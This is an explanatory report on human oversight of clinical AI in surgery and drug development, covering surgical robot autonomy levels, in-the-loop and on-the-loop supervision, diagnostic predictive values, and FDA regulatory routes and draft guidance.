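# Human oversight of clinical AI in surgery and drug development

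## What clinical AI does in the operating room and in drug development

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns medical data into predictions, recommendations or decisions about patients and treatments. In surgery, it helps doctors plan operations and navigate the body, and in a few procedures it steers a robot that does part of the cutting. Drug companies use it to choose molecules and to produce some of the evidence and paperwork that regulators use to decide whether a medicine can be sold. Human oversight means having named people who can understand, check, correct or stop these systems and who answer for the results.

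Surgeons have always been responsible for their operations, and drug companies for the data they submit. AI changes how much of the work the responsible person has done, or even seen.

Such software is already common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed over 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. Most of these devices make predictions rather than generate text or images. FDA reviewers also handled more than 500 drug submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) explains that US federal agencies have used the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI since an executive order of September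 2026, and that it covers the same systems.

The FDA regulates medicines and medical devices, including surgical robots, through separate centres. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union, but other bodies handle surgical devices there. Officials of the two agencies jointly drew up ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, published in January 2026. Device makers build the surgical tools and seek permission to sell them, and hospitals decide which to buy and who may use them. The trial sponsor, usually a drug company, is responsible for developing a new medicine. According to the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, the sponsor has to deal with the FDA over trial design and permission to begin and expand testing in people.

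### Around an operation

Before surgery, prediction models use scans, diagnoses and past records to estimate a patient's risk of complications. Planning tools turn the scans into a proposed route or implant position. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a survey by surgeons and engineers at King's College London and several hospitals, describes software that predicts how thin recording electrodes will bend on their way into the brain, which lets surgeons allow for the bend when choosing the entry point. During the operation, anaesthetists can use an index that forecasts a fall in blood pressure from the patient's monitoring signals.

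During the operation, the difficulty is matching the plan to the patient's body. Navigation systems track the instruments and show their position on the patient's scan. Some, such as Mako for hip and knee replacement and Mazor for the spine, add a robotic arm that can hold a tool to a planned path or stop it at a virtual boundary while the surgeon stays in control. The boundary may be a programmed rule rather than something a model learned from data, but either way, oversight requires the surgeon to know whether the scan still matches the patient. In brain surgery it may not, because tissue shifts after the surgeon opens the skull. Researchers are training models to predict this shift.

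A single surgeon may use AI in several of these ways. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon in Virginia, told Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, that he uses it to make measurements more precise, to use preoperative images during the operation, and afterwards to learn from the outcomes of large numbers of patients.

Keyhole surgery produces a video of the inside of the body, and much surgical AI research uses that video. Some models recognise the phase of the operation, and others label anatomy. For gallbladder removal, where a cut into the wrong duct can injure a patient for life, researchers have built models that mark "go" and "no-go" zones, where dissection looks safe or dangerous. Touch Surgery, a commercial product from Medtronic, annotates the video and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the operation ends.

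According to the King's College London survey, surgical models generalise poorly because developers have typically trained them on too few cases, on the order of dozens. A model that draws a zone correctly on one hospital's videos may draw it wrongly on another's, and the coloured overlay looks equally definite in both.

In a conventional keyhole operation, an assistant holds the camera and follows the surgeon's instruments. A robot arm can now do some of this. Camera control is a sensible task to hand over early because the surgeon notices at once when the camera is pointing the wrong way.

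Robots that operate on tissue are much less capable than their public image suggests. With da Vinci, the best-established system, the surgeon makes every cut from a console, and the robot transmits the surgeon's hand movements to instruments inside the patient, scaling them down and filtering out tremor. AquaBeam, used for prostate surgery, is more autonomous, because the surgeon marks the tissue to remove and the robot then removes it with a jet of water. Automated suturing and stapling are also becoming usable in the clinic as narrow, supervised tasks. Specialists rank such systems by level of autonomy, according to how much of the task the machine decides and carries out without the surgeon.

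A robot has removed gallbladders without human intervention, but the specimens were pig organs outside the body, without the bleeding, breathing and other conditions that make a living patient hard to operate on. Robots in clinical use still rely on direct control by a clinician for nearly everything, and most of those on the US market are in the FDA's moderate-risk device class. The FDA scheduled a public workshop, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), for 2 and 3 December to hear from makers, clinicians and patients about what may come next.

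### From molecule to medicine

The FDA divides the life of a drug into five steps: discovery, laboratory and animal research, trials in people, the agency's own review, and safety monitoring after approval. Manufacturing needs separate treatment because a company must be able to make every batch to the same standard. Friends of Cancer Research estimates that a drug takes 8.5 years on average to go from early laboratory discovery to approval.

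In drug discovery, scientists look for a compound that acts on some part of a disease. A typical AI model ranks thousands of candidate molecules by how well they are likely to bind to a chosen protein, and chemists then make and test the top-ranked ones. A bad ranking wastes their time and money, but the laboratory test exposes it before any patient is involved.

Laboratory and animal studies come next and answer basic questions about safety. Here a model may predict whether a compound will be toxic. The FDA wants such predictions used more. In July 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, described a roadmap for moving away from animal tests wherever possible, with replacements that include computer simulation, organ-on-a-chip systems and existing international data (*100 Days of Embracing Gold-Standard Science, Transparency and Common Sense*). When a simulation replaces an experiment, overseers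 lose the check that the experiment would have given on the simulation's prediction.

Trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in people. AI can be used at this stage to build digital twins. The FDA's glossary defines a digital twin as a virtual counterpart of a physical thing that keeps updating with data from the original. A patient's twin could help estimate how that patient would fare under a different treatment, and developers could combine many twins into a simulated trial population. A sponsor that uses results from such a model to support an application has to show that the model is credible for that purpose. The FDA issued draft guidance on this in January 2025.

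The application is an enormous set of documents, and sponsors can use language models to draft and summarise parts of it. FDA staff may also use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews and inspections, as National Law Review reports. Software may therefore condense a summary that other software wrote, which makes human checks at both the sponsor and the FDA more important.

In drug manufacturing, a digital twin of the production process can help engineers assess quality and adjust conditions. Before laboratory results come back, a model might use sensor data from the production line to predict whether a batch will meet its specification.

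Safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, continues for as long as people take the drug, because complete safety information is impossible at the time of approval, according to Biotility, a University of Florida programme. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. Staff sort the reports, enter the data, check its quality and assess each case medically. AI can pick the side effects out of free text, translate them into standard codes and flag reports that seem to be duplicates.

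An error in the operating room usually harms one patient, often within minutes, while an error in drug development can remain in a dataset for years and then affect everyone who takes the medicine. Surgical oversight therefore depends heavily on attention and speed. Drug companies have time to check, but they may find little that looks wrong.

### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect, while a human-on-the-loop system acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene.

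In robot-assisted spine surgery, planning software proposes a path for a screw, and the robot arm does not move to it until the surgeon has accepted or changed the path. This puts the surgeon in the loop. With AquaBeam, the surgeon is on the loop for part of the operation. The surgeon approves the plan beforehand, then watches and can halt the robot while it cuts. One procedure can thus contain both arrangements, so whoever sets up oversight has to choose the arrangement for each step rather than once for the whole device.

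The drug example is the handling of duplicate reports in safety monitoring. If software only flags suspected pairs and a safety officer decides on each one, there is a human in the loop. If the software deletes suspected duplicates itself and staff monitor its work, they are on the loop. *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, a December 2025 report by an expert group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), notes that an organisation can flag pairs generously when a person will review them all, but should be more conservative when deletion is automatic, since a wrongly deleted report may be the one that reveals a danger.

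The group adds a third arrangement, human in command, which is the power to decide whether and when to use a system. It also acknowledges that sources distinguish these terms differently. The King's College London survey classes all present surgical robots, including AquaBeam, as human-in-the-loop. The FDA's glossary uses the same phrase for a machine-learning process in which people repeatedly interact with a model to improve its accuracy. To distinguish levels of human involvement, the glossary uses the terms assistive AI, such as a program that shows a radiologist where an abnormality may be, and autonomous AI, such as one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the report with no radiologist involved. A hospital that sees "human in the loop" in a brochure or policy should ask who does what, and when.

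### How often an alarm is right

A person who checks AI output needs some idea of how often it is wrong. Makers usually quote sensitivity, the share of real cases that the tool catches, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the tool correctly does not flag. To judge whether a particular alarm is likely to be true, a doctor instead needs the positive predictive value, the share of the tool's alarms that are true. Clinicians tend to misread sensitivity and specificity because they want to know whether the patient with the positive test is ill, according to *Diagnostic tests performance indices*. Data scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and drug-safety documents often use these terms.

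*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The commercial tools caught about 90% of bleeds and correctly cleared about 95% of scans without one. But at those rates, if one scan in 20 shows a bleed, about half of the alerts are false. In a single-centre Swedish study in the same review, 82% of alerts were true.

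The positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. When few of them have it, even a small error rate among the healthy majority can produce more false positives than there are real cases. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a German calculation for a rapid COVID-19 test. With 5 infected people in every 10,000, only 2% of positive results were true. With 1,000 in every 10,000, about 82% of positives from the same test were true. Drug safety has far more extreme cases, such as a hypothetical database described by CIOMS's experts, which holds a million reports, one in ten of which has a duplicate. The chance that two reports picked at random form a duplicate pair is 1 in 10 million.

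Doctors do not reliably distinguish a tool's specificity from the share of its alarms that are true. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems on this to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence, although senior doctors did better than residents. The sample was small and came from two hospitals and one university, but earlier studies spanning about forty years found doctors making the same mistake. A surgeon or safety officer who takes "95% specific" to mean that 95% of alarms are true will trust the tool too much. The maker cannot supply the true share in advance, because it depends on the patients or reports at the place where the tool is used.

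## Deciding how much human control a use needs

How closely a person has to supervise a tool depends on more than its error rate. It also depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone can undo it, how long a person has to step in, whether a person can see the error at all, and whether an independent check follows. A brain-bleed detector can be useful even if half its alerts are false, because a radiologist looks at the scan before anyone treats the patient. A bone-cutting robot that went wrong in one operation out of a hundred would be unacceptable, because a wrong cut can't be undone.

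Some serious errors can be reversed. Software that wrongly deletes a side-effect report may hide a dangerous reaction to a drug, but someone can restore the report the next day if the company keeps a copy. A water jet that removes too much of the prostate does permanent damage. An irreversible action therefore needs a human decision beforehand, while a check afterwards is sometimes enough for a reversible one.

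A person who sees an error may still be too late to stop it. A surgeon can study a proposed screw path for several minutes but has seconds or less to react once a cutting tool is moving. When time is that short, human control depends mainly on approving the plan beforehand, and the robot needs built-in limits that stop it automatically.

Some errors are invisible to the person on duty. A surgeon notices when the camera wanders, but a forecast of low blood pressure is much harder to judge. If the anaesthetist treats the patient and the pressure never falls, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. A safety officer who reads a software summary of a case report cannot see what it left out without opening the original. Human approval under these conditions provides little protection against such errors.

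A later check can make up for weak control earlier if it uses different evidence. For example, a laboratory test of a molecule does not depend on the model that ranked it. A second reader who has already seen the AI's answer is less independent. A language model that shortens another model's summary does not check that summary against the original.

US rules on decision-support software already depend partly on these points. Heather Agler (2026), deputy director of the FDA's office for surgical and infection-control devices, explains in the slides *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Agler gives time-critical advice as an example that does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA also leaves low-risk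 wellness products, such as fitness trackers and sleep monitors, largely alone.

### Levels of autonomy in surgery

For surgical robots, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more specific scale of who does what, called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics. The paper, mostly by neurosurgeons and engineers at Mount Sinai in New York, adapts the scale from earlier six-level schemes and grades each robot by the most autonomous thing it can do.

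- Level 0, no autonomy. The surgeon operates without a robot.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The surgeon directly and continuously controls every movement. The robot may filter out tremor, track instruments or resist when a tool reaches a boundary.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The surgeon supplies the necessary information and selects a preprogrammed action, which the robot then carries out without continuous control.
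- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot generates possible strategies for this particular patient from scans or other data. The surgeon picks or revises one, and the robot carries it out while monitoring the operation.
- Level 4, high-level autonomy. The robot selects the plan it rates best and the surgeon approves it. The robot then makes minor changes by itself and may ask the surgeon to take over when its uncertainty is too high, but it must be able to finish without help.
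- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot selects and carries out the plan without prior approval and copes with complications. The surgeon may still watch and step in.

At level 1, the surgeon oversees the robot by controlling it by hand. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon is in the loop when choosing the action or plan and on the loop while the robot carries it out. The surgeon approves a plan at both levels 3 and 4, but at level 4 receives only one finished plan. With nothing to compare it with, the surgeon may find it harder to notice that a better plan existed. At level 5, the surgeon is on the loop at most.

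In 2023, Lee and colleagues searched three FDA databases for surgical robots that the agency had cleared since 2015. One researcher screened 37,981 records and identified 49 distinct robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3, the highest level found. Da Vinci, which the surgeon controls entirely, is a level 1 system, and AquaBeam was at level 2.

The three level 3 robots all prepare a plan and then act on it, but they do very different jobs. TSolution One plans and mills bone for knee and hip replacements, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. A badly milled thigh bone can cripple someone, whereas a badly chosen follicle is a cosmetic problem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scale doesn't capture this difference, writing that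 "risk is ultimately procedure-specific".

The level also does not show whether a robot uses AI. The FDA documents for the three level 3 robots did not mention machine learning, although the maker of one, ARTAS iX, advertised that it used the technology. The two robots in the review whose FDA documents mentioned machine learning used it for narrower jobs such as moving the camera and taking measurements. So a robot that follows fixed rules can act more independently than one that learned from data, and the surgeon has to supervise both.

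The more autonomous robots more often had clinical test data from patients. All three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2 had such data, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1. These numbers are small, and the FDA had placed all the robots in the same moderate-risk class.

*Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, places robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and the robotic delivery of focused radiation to the brain, but Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3. They left out radiation robots because those robots need no incision.

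The count of 49 is out of date, because in March 2025 the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous knee-replacement robot from Monogram, which Zimmer Biomet (2025) acquired later that year. The robot works from a CT scan, and Zimmer Biomet expected to sell it with its own implants by early 2027. A version that the maker calls "fully autonomous" entered a clinical study in July 2025. MedTech Dive reported the first operation in which such a robot sawed the bone for a patient's knee replacement, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. According to MedTech Dive, the trial is to cover 102 knee replacements, with three months of follow-up, and the company planned to launch this version in late 2027 or early 2028. Despite the maker's label, a robot that cuts to a plan the surgeon approved would not reach level 5.

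Most of the other new systems are less autonomous. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one centred in the picture. This looks like level 2 by Lee and colleagues' definitions. MassRobotics reports that a robot from the Canadian company Revolve Surgical works under the surgeon's direct control, so that robot is level 1. Medtronic's Stealth AXiS, which the FDA cleared in February 2026, combines planning, navigation and robotics for spinal surgery, according to The Robot Report's *Medtronic earns FDA clearance for Stealth AXiS spinal surgery system* (2026).

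Laboratory work is further ahead. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review of robots that learn by trial and error, cites a survey of AI that works during robotic operations. Nearly all of that AI was still at the preclinical stage, and no reinforcement learning system had been through a trial in people. The FDA has issued draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit, as Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*.

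### How independently software acts, and what a mistake costs

The surgical scale does not fit software that gives advice or orders a drug. FDA staff addressed such software in August 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, often in reply to open-ended requests. The agency says this discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to act on the ideas in it. The comment period closed on 19 October.

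The paper suggests placing each function on two axes, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). One axis is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. Functions at the next level direct an action, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care. Those at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone, for instance by prescribing a drug.

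The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat acts as independently as software that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, but a mistake with the clot-dissolving drug could kill. Advice also varies in potential harm. According to the device consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high.

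The amount of human control an output needs depends on more than its wording. Hall Render, another law firm, explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it never uses the word "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also start with general facts and end with instructions, in which case a tester who looks only at the first reply will underestimate the control needed. Arnold & Porter note in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA is considering whether patients need more protection than clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge how reliable an answer is.

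Designers can lower a function's independence by restricting what the software may do. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model talks with the user, but the medical rules come from a fixed protocol.

Adrienne Lenz, a device-regulation consultant, compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm, which device makers already assess under the risk-management standard ISO 14971. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) reasons that as software becomes more independent, oversight falls and harm from a wrong output becomes more likely. This is plausible, but it assumes that the supervising person catches errors, and users often cannot verify laboratory tests, measurements and processed signals. The FDA is considering moving these outputs higher on the consequences axis. They would fit better under probability, because being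 hard to check makes a wrong blood result more likely to go unnoticed but no more harmful.

A hospital or company can therefore use the grid to sort its tools, but not yet to decide what to do with them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not tied positions on the grid to the existing device classes or to amounts of evidence. The law firm also notes that the grid resembles the FDA's draft matrix for AI in drug applications, which is one reason to use the same approach in both fields. Neither axis measures how much time a person has to step in or how strong later checks are, so an overseer has to assess both separately.

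### What autonomy adds to the risk

Agler's slides name six risks that autonomy can introduce:

- A machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.
- Patients may come to harm, for example through a misdiagnosis, uncontrolled bleeding or the wrong dose of a drug.
- Users may reject the system's advice or actions and lose the benefit.
- The system may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a change in the patient.
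- Clinicians may defer to the machine over their own judgement even when it is wrong, which is automation bias.
- Users who handle the device less may lose track of the state of the patient or the machine. This is loss of situational awareness.

No single safeguard covers all of these. An approval step lets a person stop an error before it happens, but it does not help if automation bias leads that person to approve whatever appears. A surgeon who is asked to watch the robot can lose situational awareness. A level 4 robot that hands back control when it becomes uncertain does so at the hardest moment of the operation, to a surgeon who may have spent the past half hour watching.

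Agler lists human factors testing (trials of how people use the device), bench tests, animal and clinical studies, accuracy tests and algorithm validation as mitigations. Manufacturers do most of this work before the device is sold. Hospitals still have to decide who watches the device, who takes over from it and how that person stays informed.

Agler lists the benefits of autonomy alongside its risks: more consistent work, less fatigue, and specialist procedures in places without specialists. An overseer who insists on manual control gives up these benefits, and manual control may be riskier than autonomy when the team is tired.

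### Eight uses compared

The table applies the four considerations to uses from both fields. The entries are judgements, not regulators' ratings, and local facts can change them.

| Use | If the output is wrong | Time to step in | Independent check | Oversight that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that keeps the camera on the surgeon's instruments | Brief loss of the view, easy to reverse | Seconds, and the surgeon sees it at once | Hardly needed | On the loop, with instant manual control |
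| "No-go" zones on the video during gallbladder removal | Possible permanent injury to a bile duct | Until the surgeon cuts, often seconds | The surgeon's own identification of the ducts, if it comes before the overlay | In the loop: the overlay advises and the surgeon decides every cut |
| Planned path for a screw in the spine | Possible nerve damage, sometimes permanent | Minutes, before drilling | Imaging in the operating room | In the loop: the surgeon approves each path after confirming that the scan still matches the patient |
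| Robot that mills bone or removes prostate tissue to a plan | Severe and irreversible | Minutes for the plan, seconds or less during cutting | None before the tissue is gone | In the loop for the plan, on the loop for the cut, with fixed boundaries and a stop control |
| Ranking of candidate molecules | Wasted laboratory work, or a good compound overlooked | Weeks | A laboratory test of each molecule chosen, none of those passed over | No approval of single outputs; chemists also test some low-ranked molecules |
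| Automatic deletion of duplicate side-effect reports | A lost warning about a drug | None if the software erases the report, months if it keeps a copy | None, unless staff sample the deletions | In the loop for permanent deletion; on the loop, with sampling, if staff can restore reports |
| Simulated patients as evidence in a drug trial | A wrong decision that affects everyone who takes the drug | Months | The regulator's review, which depends partly on what the sponsor sends | Experts test the model before use, and a named person approves reliance on it |
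| Prediction of batch quality from production sensors | Many patients receive a substandard medicine | Hours or days, until release | Laboratory tests, if the company still runs them | In the loop for release; on the loop for small adjustments within set limits |

In two rows, the independent check is weaker than it looks. Laboratory tests expose molecules that the model ranked too high, but nobody tests the ones it ranked too low, so a model can consistently overlook good compounds for years. Chemists can detect this only by testing a few molecules that the model rejected. With drug batches, the laboratory test is a strong check as long as the company keeps running it. A company that stops testing because the sensors predict so well no longer has a reason for light supervision, because the person who releases the batch now depends on the prediction.

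For each use, someone also has to write down how human control will work. *The robotic PIANO*, an October 2026 review of human factors in robotic surgery, has a good list of what should be stated for each automated function: where it works and under what conditions, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who may override it and who is responsible for supervising it. A drug company could use almost the same list.

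### The cost of approving everything

Someone who runs a busy service may object that approving every output wastes attention on harmless uses. For example, suppose a safety officer has to approve 400 coded terms a day, at half a minute each, and one in a hundred is wrong. The officer spends three hours and twenty minutes a day checking terms of which about four are wrong, most of them trivially, and has that much less time for the reports that describe a death.

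Hall Render reports that the FDA's discussion paper considers over-escalation as well as under-escalation by software that decides when a patient needs more care, because needless referrals use up resources, worry patients and reduce trust over time. A system that sends every output to a supervisor has a similar fault. The paper also includes less demanding forms of control. Arnold & Porter describe clinicians periodically reviewing a sample of outputs, and "shadow deployment", in which a tool runs in the live workflow without affecting care while its makers learn how often it is wrong.

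So the objection holds for camera control, molecule ranking and other uses where errors do little harm and are easy to see, or where a later step catches them. It fails for rare, severe errors among mostly harmless outputs, because a sample measures the average and misses most individual cases. If a tool produces 100,000 outputs a year, ten of them dangerous, and staff review a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten and the tool appears to have an excellent record. For these uses, a person has to approve the outputs that could do serious harm, or the designers have to prevent the software from acting on such outputs alone. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper lists human checkpoints before irreversible actions among the abilities to test in software that carries out several steps by itself.

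It is safer to identify dangerous outputs by the type of action than by the software's own confidence, since software can be confidently wrong. A company might let its system merge reports of mild rashes but require a person to approve any merger involving a death or a birth defect.

A harmless use can also become risky when its purpose changes, so a new purpose should trigger a new assessment even if the software has stayed the same. For example, a surgeon may use automatic labels on an operation video only to find the interesting parts. If the hospital later uses the same labels to judge which trainees are ready to operate alone, a mistake affects a career and possibly patients, and the old decision to skip approval is no longer justified.

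## What regulators require of surgical AI

The FDA judges a device by its intended use, meaning what its maker sells it for, so a maker that adds a new use often needs new permission. Which of three routes a product takes to market largely determines how much evidence the agency sees and how closely it examines the surgeon's part in using the device.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most surgical robots and surgical AI fall into Class II, the moderate-risk class, and usually reach hospitals through a 510(k) submission. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, that has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Bench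 and software tests are often enough, which is why most of the level 1 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed had no clinical test data.

A 510(k) can also extend a robot to a new operation. In December 2025 the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP for nipple-sparing mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but leaves the nipple. AJRC (2026) petitioned the agency to withdraw that use and to restore two safety warnings about robotic mastectomy, which it issued in 2019 and 2021 and removed in 2024.

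FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and clinicians, helps explain the petitioners' concern. It still states that the agency has authorised no robot for mastectomy, and it explains that clearances for other operations common in cancer patients, such as removal of the womb or prostate, relied on 30 days of follow-up. Thirty days is long enough to reveal bleeding or infection but not whether a cancer comes back, and a surgeon cannot find that out by supervising the robot, however well they do it.

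When a moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA reviews the device on its own evidence and sets "special controls", which bind that device and every later one of the same type. The new device can then serve as a predicate. Virtual Incision's surgical robot took this route in February 2024. Innolitics' *DEN230025* reproduces its special controls, which include tests with users to show that the robot's controls support safe use wherever staff will operate it. The labelling must list the procedures for which the robot is safe and summarise the clinical results, including adverse events.

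The clinical evidence for a De Novo device can still be thin. Hominis, a robot for removing the womb through the vagina, had one study of 30 patients with no comparison group, according to Innolitics' *Hominis Surgical System*. The surgeons finished every operation without switching to open or manual keyhole surgery, but with only 30 operations, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about one in ten. No patient died or needed a second operation, although 23% healed slowly at the top of the vagina. The maker also measured the robot's accuracy and delay and tested it on ewes and cadavers. It had to provide training for all users.

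High-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval (PMA). The maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and cannot rely on its resemblance to an older product. Agler also lists an exemption for devices that serve fewer than 8,000 US patients a year. Their makers need only show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

### What happens when a robot does more by itself

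Agler warns makers that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so that a Class II product may then need a PMA. This follows from the 510(k) test for equivalence. The FDA's record for one type of keyhole robot describes mechanical arms "controlled by a qualified surgeon". Suppose the maker of such a robot adds software that places stitches by itself. The arms are the same, but there are now questions about what happens if the tissue moves and whether the surgeon can stop the needle in time. If the FDA regards these as different questions of safety, the 510(k) fails, and the maker has to try De Novo or a PMA.

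So far, modest autonomy has not had this effect. Maestro, which moves the camera by itself, went through the 510(k) pathway. Even the three level 3 robots in Lee and colleagues' review were in Class II. A predicate can be fairly autonomous, so the maker of a new bone-milling robot can compare that robot with an older one.

The FDA's public description of surgical robots is out of date. Its web page says a robotically assisted device is not really a robot because it "cannot perform surgery without direct human control". That is true of da Vinci, but AquaBeam removes prostate tissue while the surgeon only watches. A hospital therefore can't infer from the word "cleared" how much a machine does alone, or whether anyone tested how surgeons take over from it.

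Through the Q-Submission programme, makers can put questions to the FDA before they finish a design, and they normally receive written feedback within 70 days. Agler urges companies adding autonomy to ask early, since their devices may need specialised human-factors tests or fall under existing guidance, such as that for closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment according to the patient's signals.

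### The 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots

On 24 September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit. Medmarc, which insures device companies, writes in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that the draft appears to be the device centre's first formal guidance on the subject. American surgeons have used robots since 1992, and the FDA (2015) wrote for a 2015 workshop that fully autonomous surgical technology might eventually arrive.

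The 50-page draft, as Kelly reported, includes criteria for latency, stability, motion control, visualisation, labelling and training. These criteria determine whether a surgeon at a console really controls the instruments.

Latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's, or between an event in the body and its appearance on the screen. If an instrument moves at 20 millimetres a second and the picture lags by a fifth of a second, the tip is 4 millimetres beyond where the surgeon sees it. Stability means the arm settles after a movement instead of shaking or overshooting. If the arm is unstable, a surgeon's correction can cause a second error. Good position control puts the instrument where the surgeon sends it and keeps it there. Visualisation matters more than in open surgery because a surgeon at a console can feel the tissue little or not at all and must judge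 it mostly by eye.

Hospitals can learn from a device's labelling which operations and instruments the maker has tested. The FDA checks that makers run adequate training programmes, but it does not supervise or accredit physicians' training, which is the responsibility of makers, physicians and hospitals. The agency expects hospitals to ensure that surgeons have the right credentials, and warns that models can differ in how they work. A clearance may therefore depend on users being well trained, even though no regulator has assessed them.

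The FDA has separate guidance on human-factors testing for all devices. *CDRH New* (2026), its device centre's list of updates, includes a July public briefing on the final version. In an earlier draft, the FDA asked makers to report whether a device involves critical tasks, in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm. It also asked them to test their safeguards and describe the remaining risks.

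Taking over from a robot when something goes wrong is such a task. A useful test would have surgeons supervise a simulated operation without knowing when, or whether, a fault will occur. If the tester warns them, the test measures how fast they react but not how well they supervise.

The draft does not settle how to judge supervision of this kind. It covers robots under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner but, as Medmarc reports, excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. It also excludes robots that guide catheters. The FDA says only that some of the recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems. It is therefore unclear whether the draft covers machines like AquaBeam, which act by themselves but under supervision.

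Industry and patient groups asked for other changes. They want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA's answer on simulation could affect human oversight, because a simulator lets testers stage a dangerous failure without endangering anyone.

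The FDA intends to finish the guidance quickly. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

The FDA's workshop on 2 and 3 December dealt with the machines that the draft excludes. Its purpose was to discuss terminology, the main technical considerations, the likely benefits and risks of autonomous and remote operation, and future policy, including policy for products not yet on sale. Agreed terms would help because manufacturers, researchers and the FDA use "human in the loop" and "autonomous" in different ways.

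In August another health agency, ARPA-H, announced up to $175.3 million in funding over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

### When advice counts as a device

Much surgical software never touches the patient and only advises the surgeon. Congress exempted some of it from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As Agler's slides summarise the law, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

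- It does not acquire or process medical images or physiological signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations.

The last condition makes the clinician the safeguard instead of the FDA. A hospital that buys exempt software therefore relies on its own staff to do the checking, and should make sure they have the time and information to do it.

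The table applies the conditions to tools a surgical department might use. The verdicts are judgements, and a maker's exact claims can change them.

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score from diagnoses and past records, days before surgery | May be exempt | No images or signals, and time to review the factors behind the score |
| The same score, updated during surgery to urge an immediate change of plan | Device | The surgeon has no time to review the basis |
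| Summary of the patient's notes with a suggested procedure | May be exempt | The surgeon can check it against the original notes |
| Screw or implant plan from a CT scan | Device | Processes medical images |
| Forecast of low blood pressure from the monitor | Device | Processes physiological signals, and the advice is urgent |
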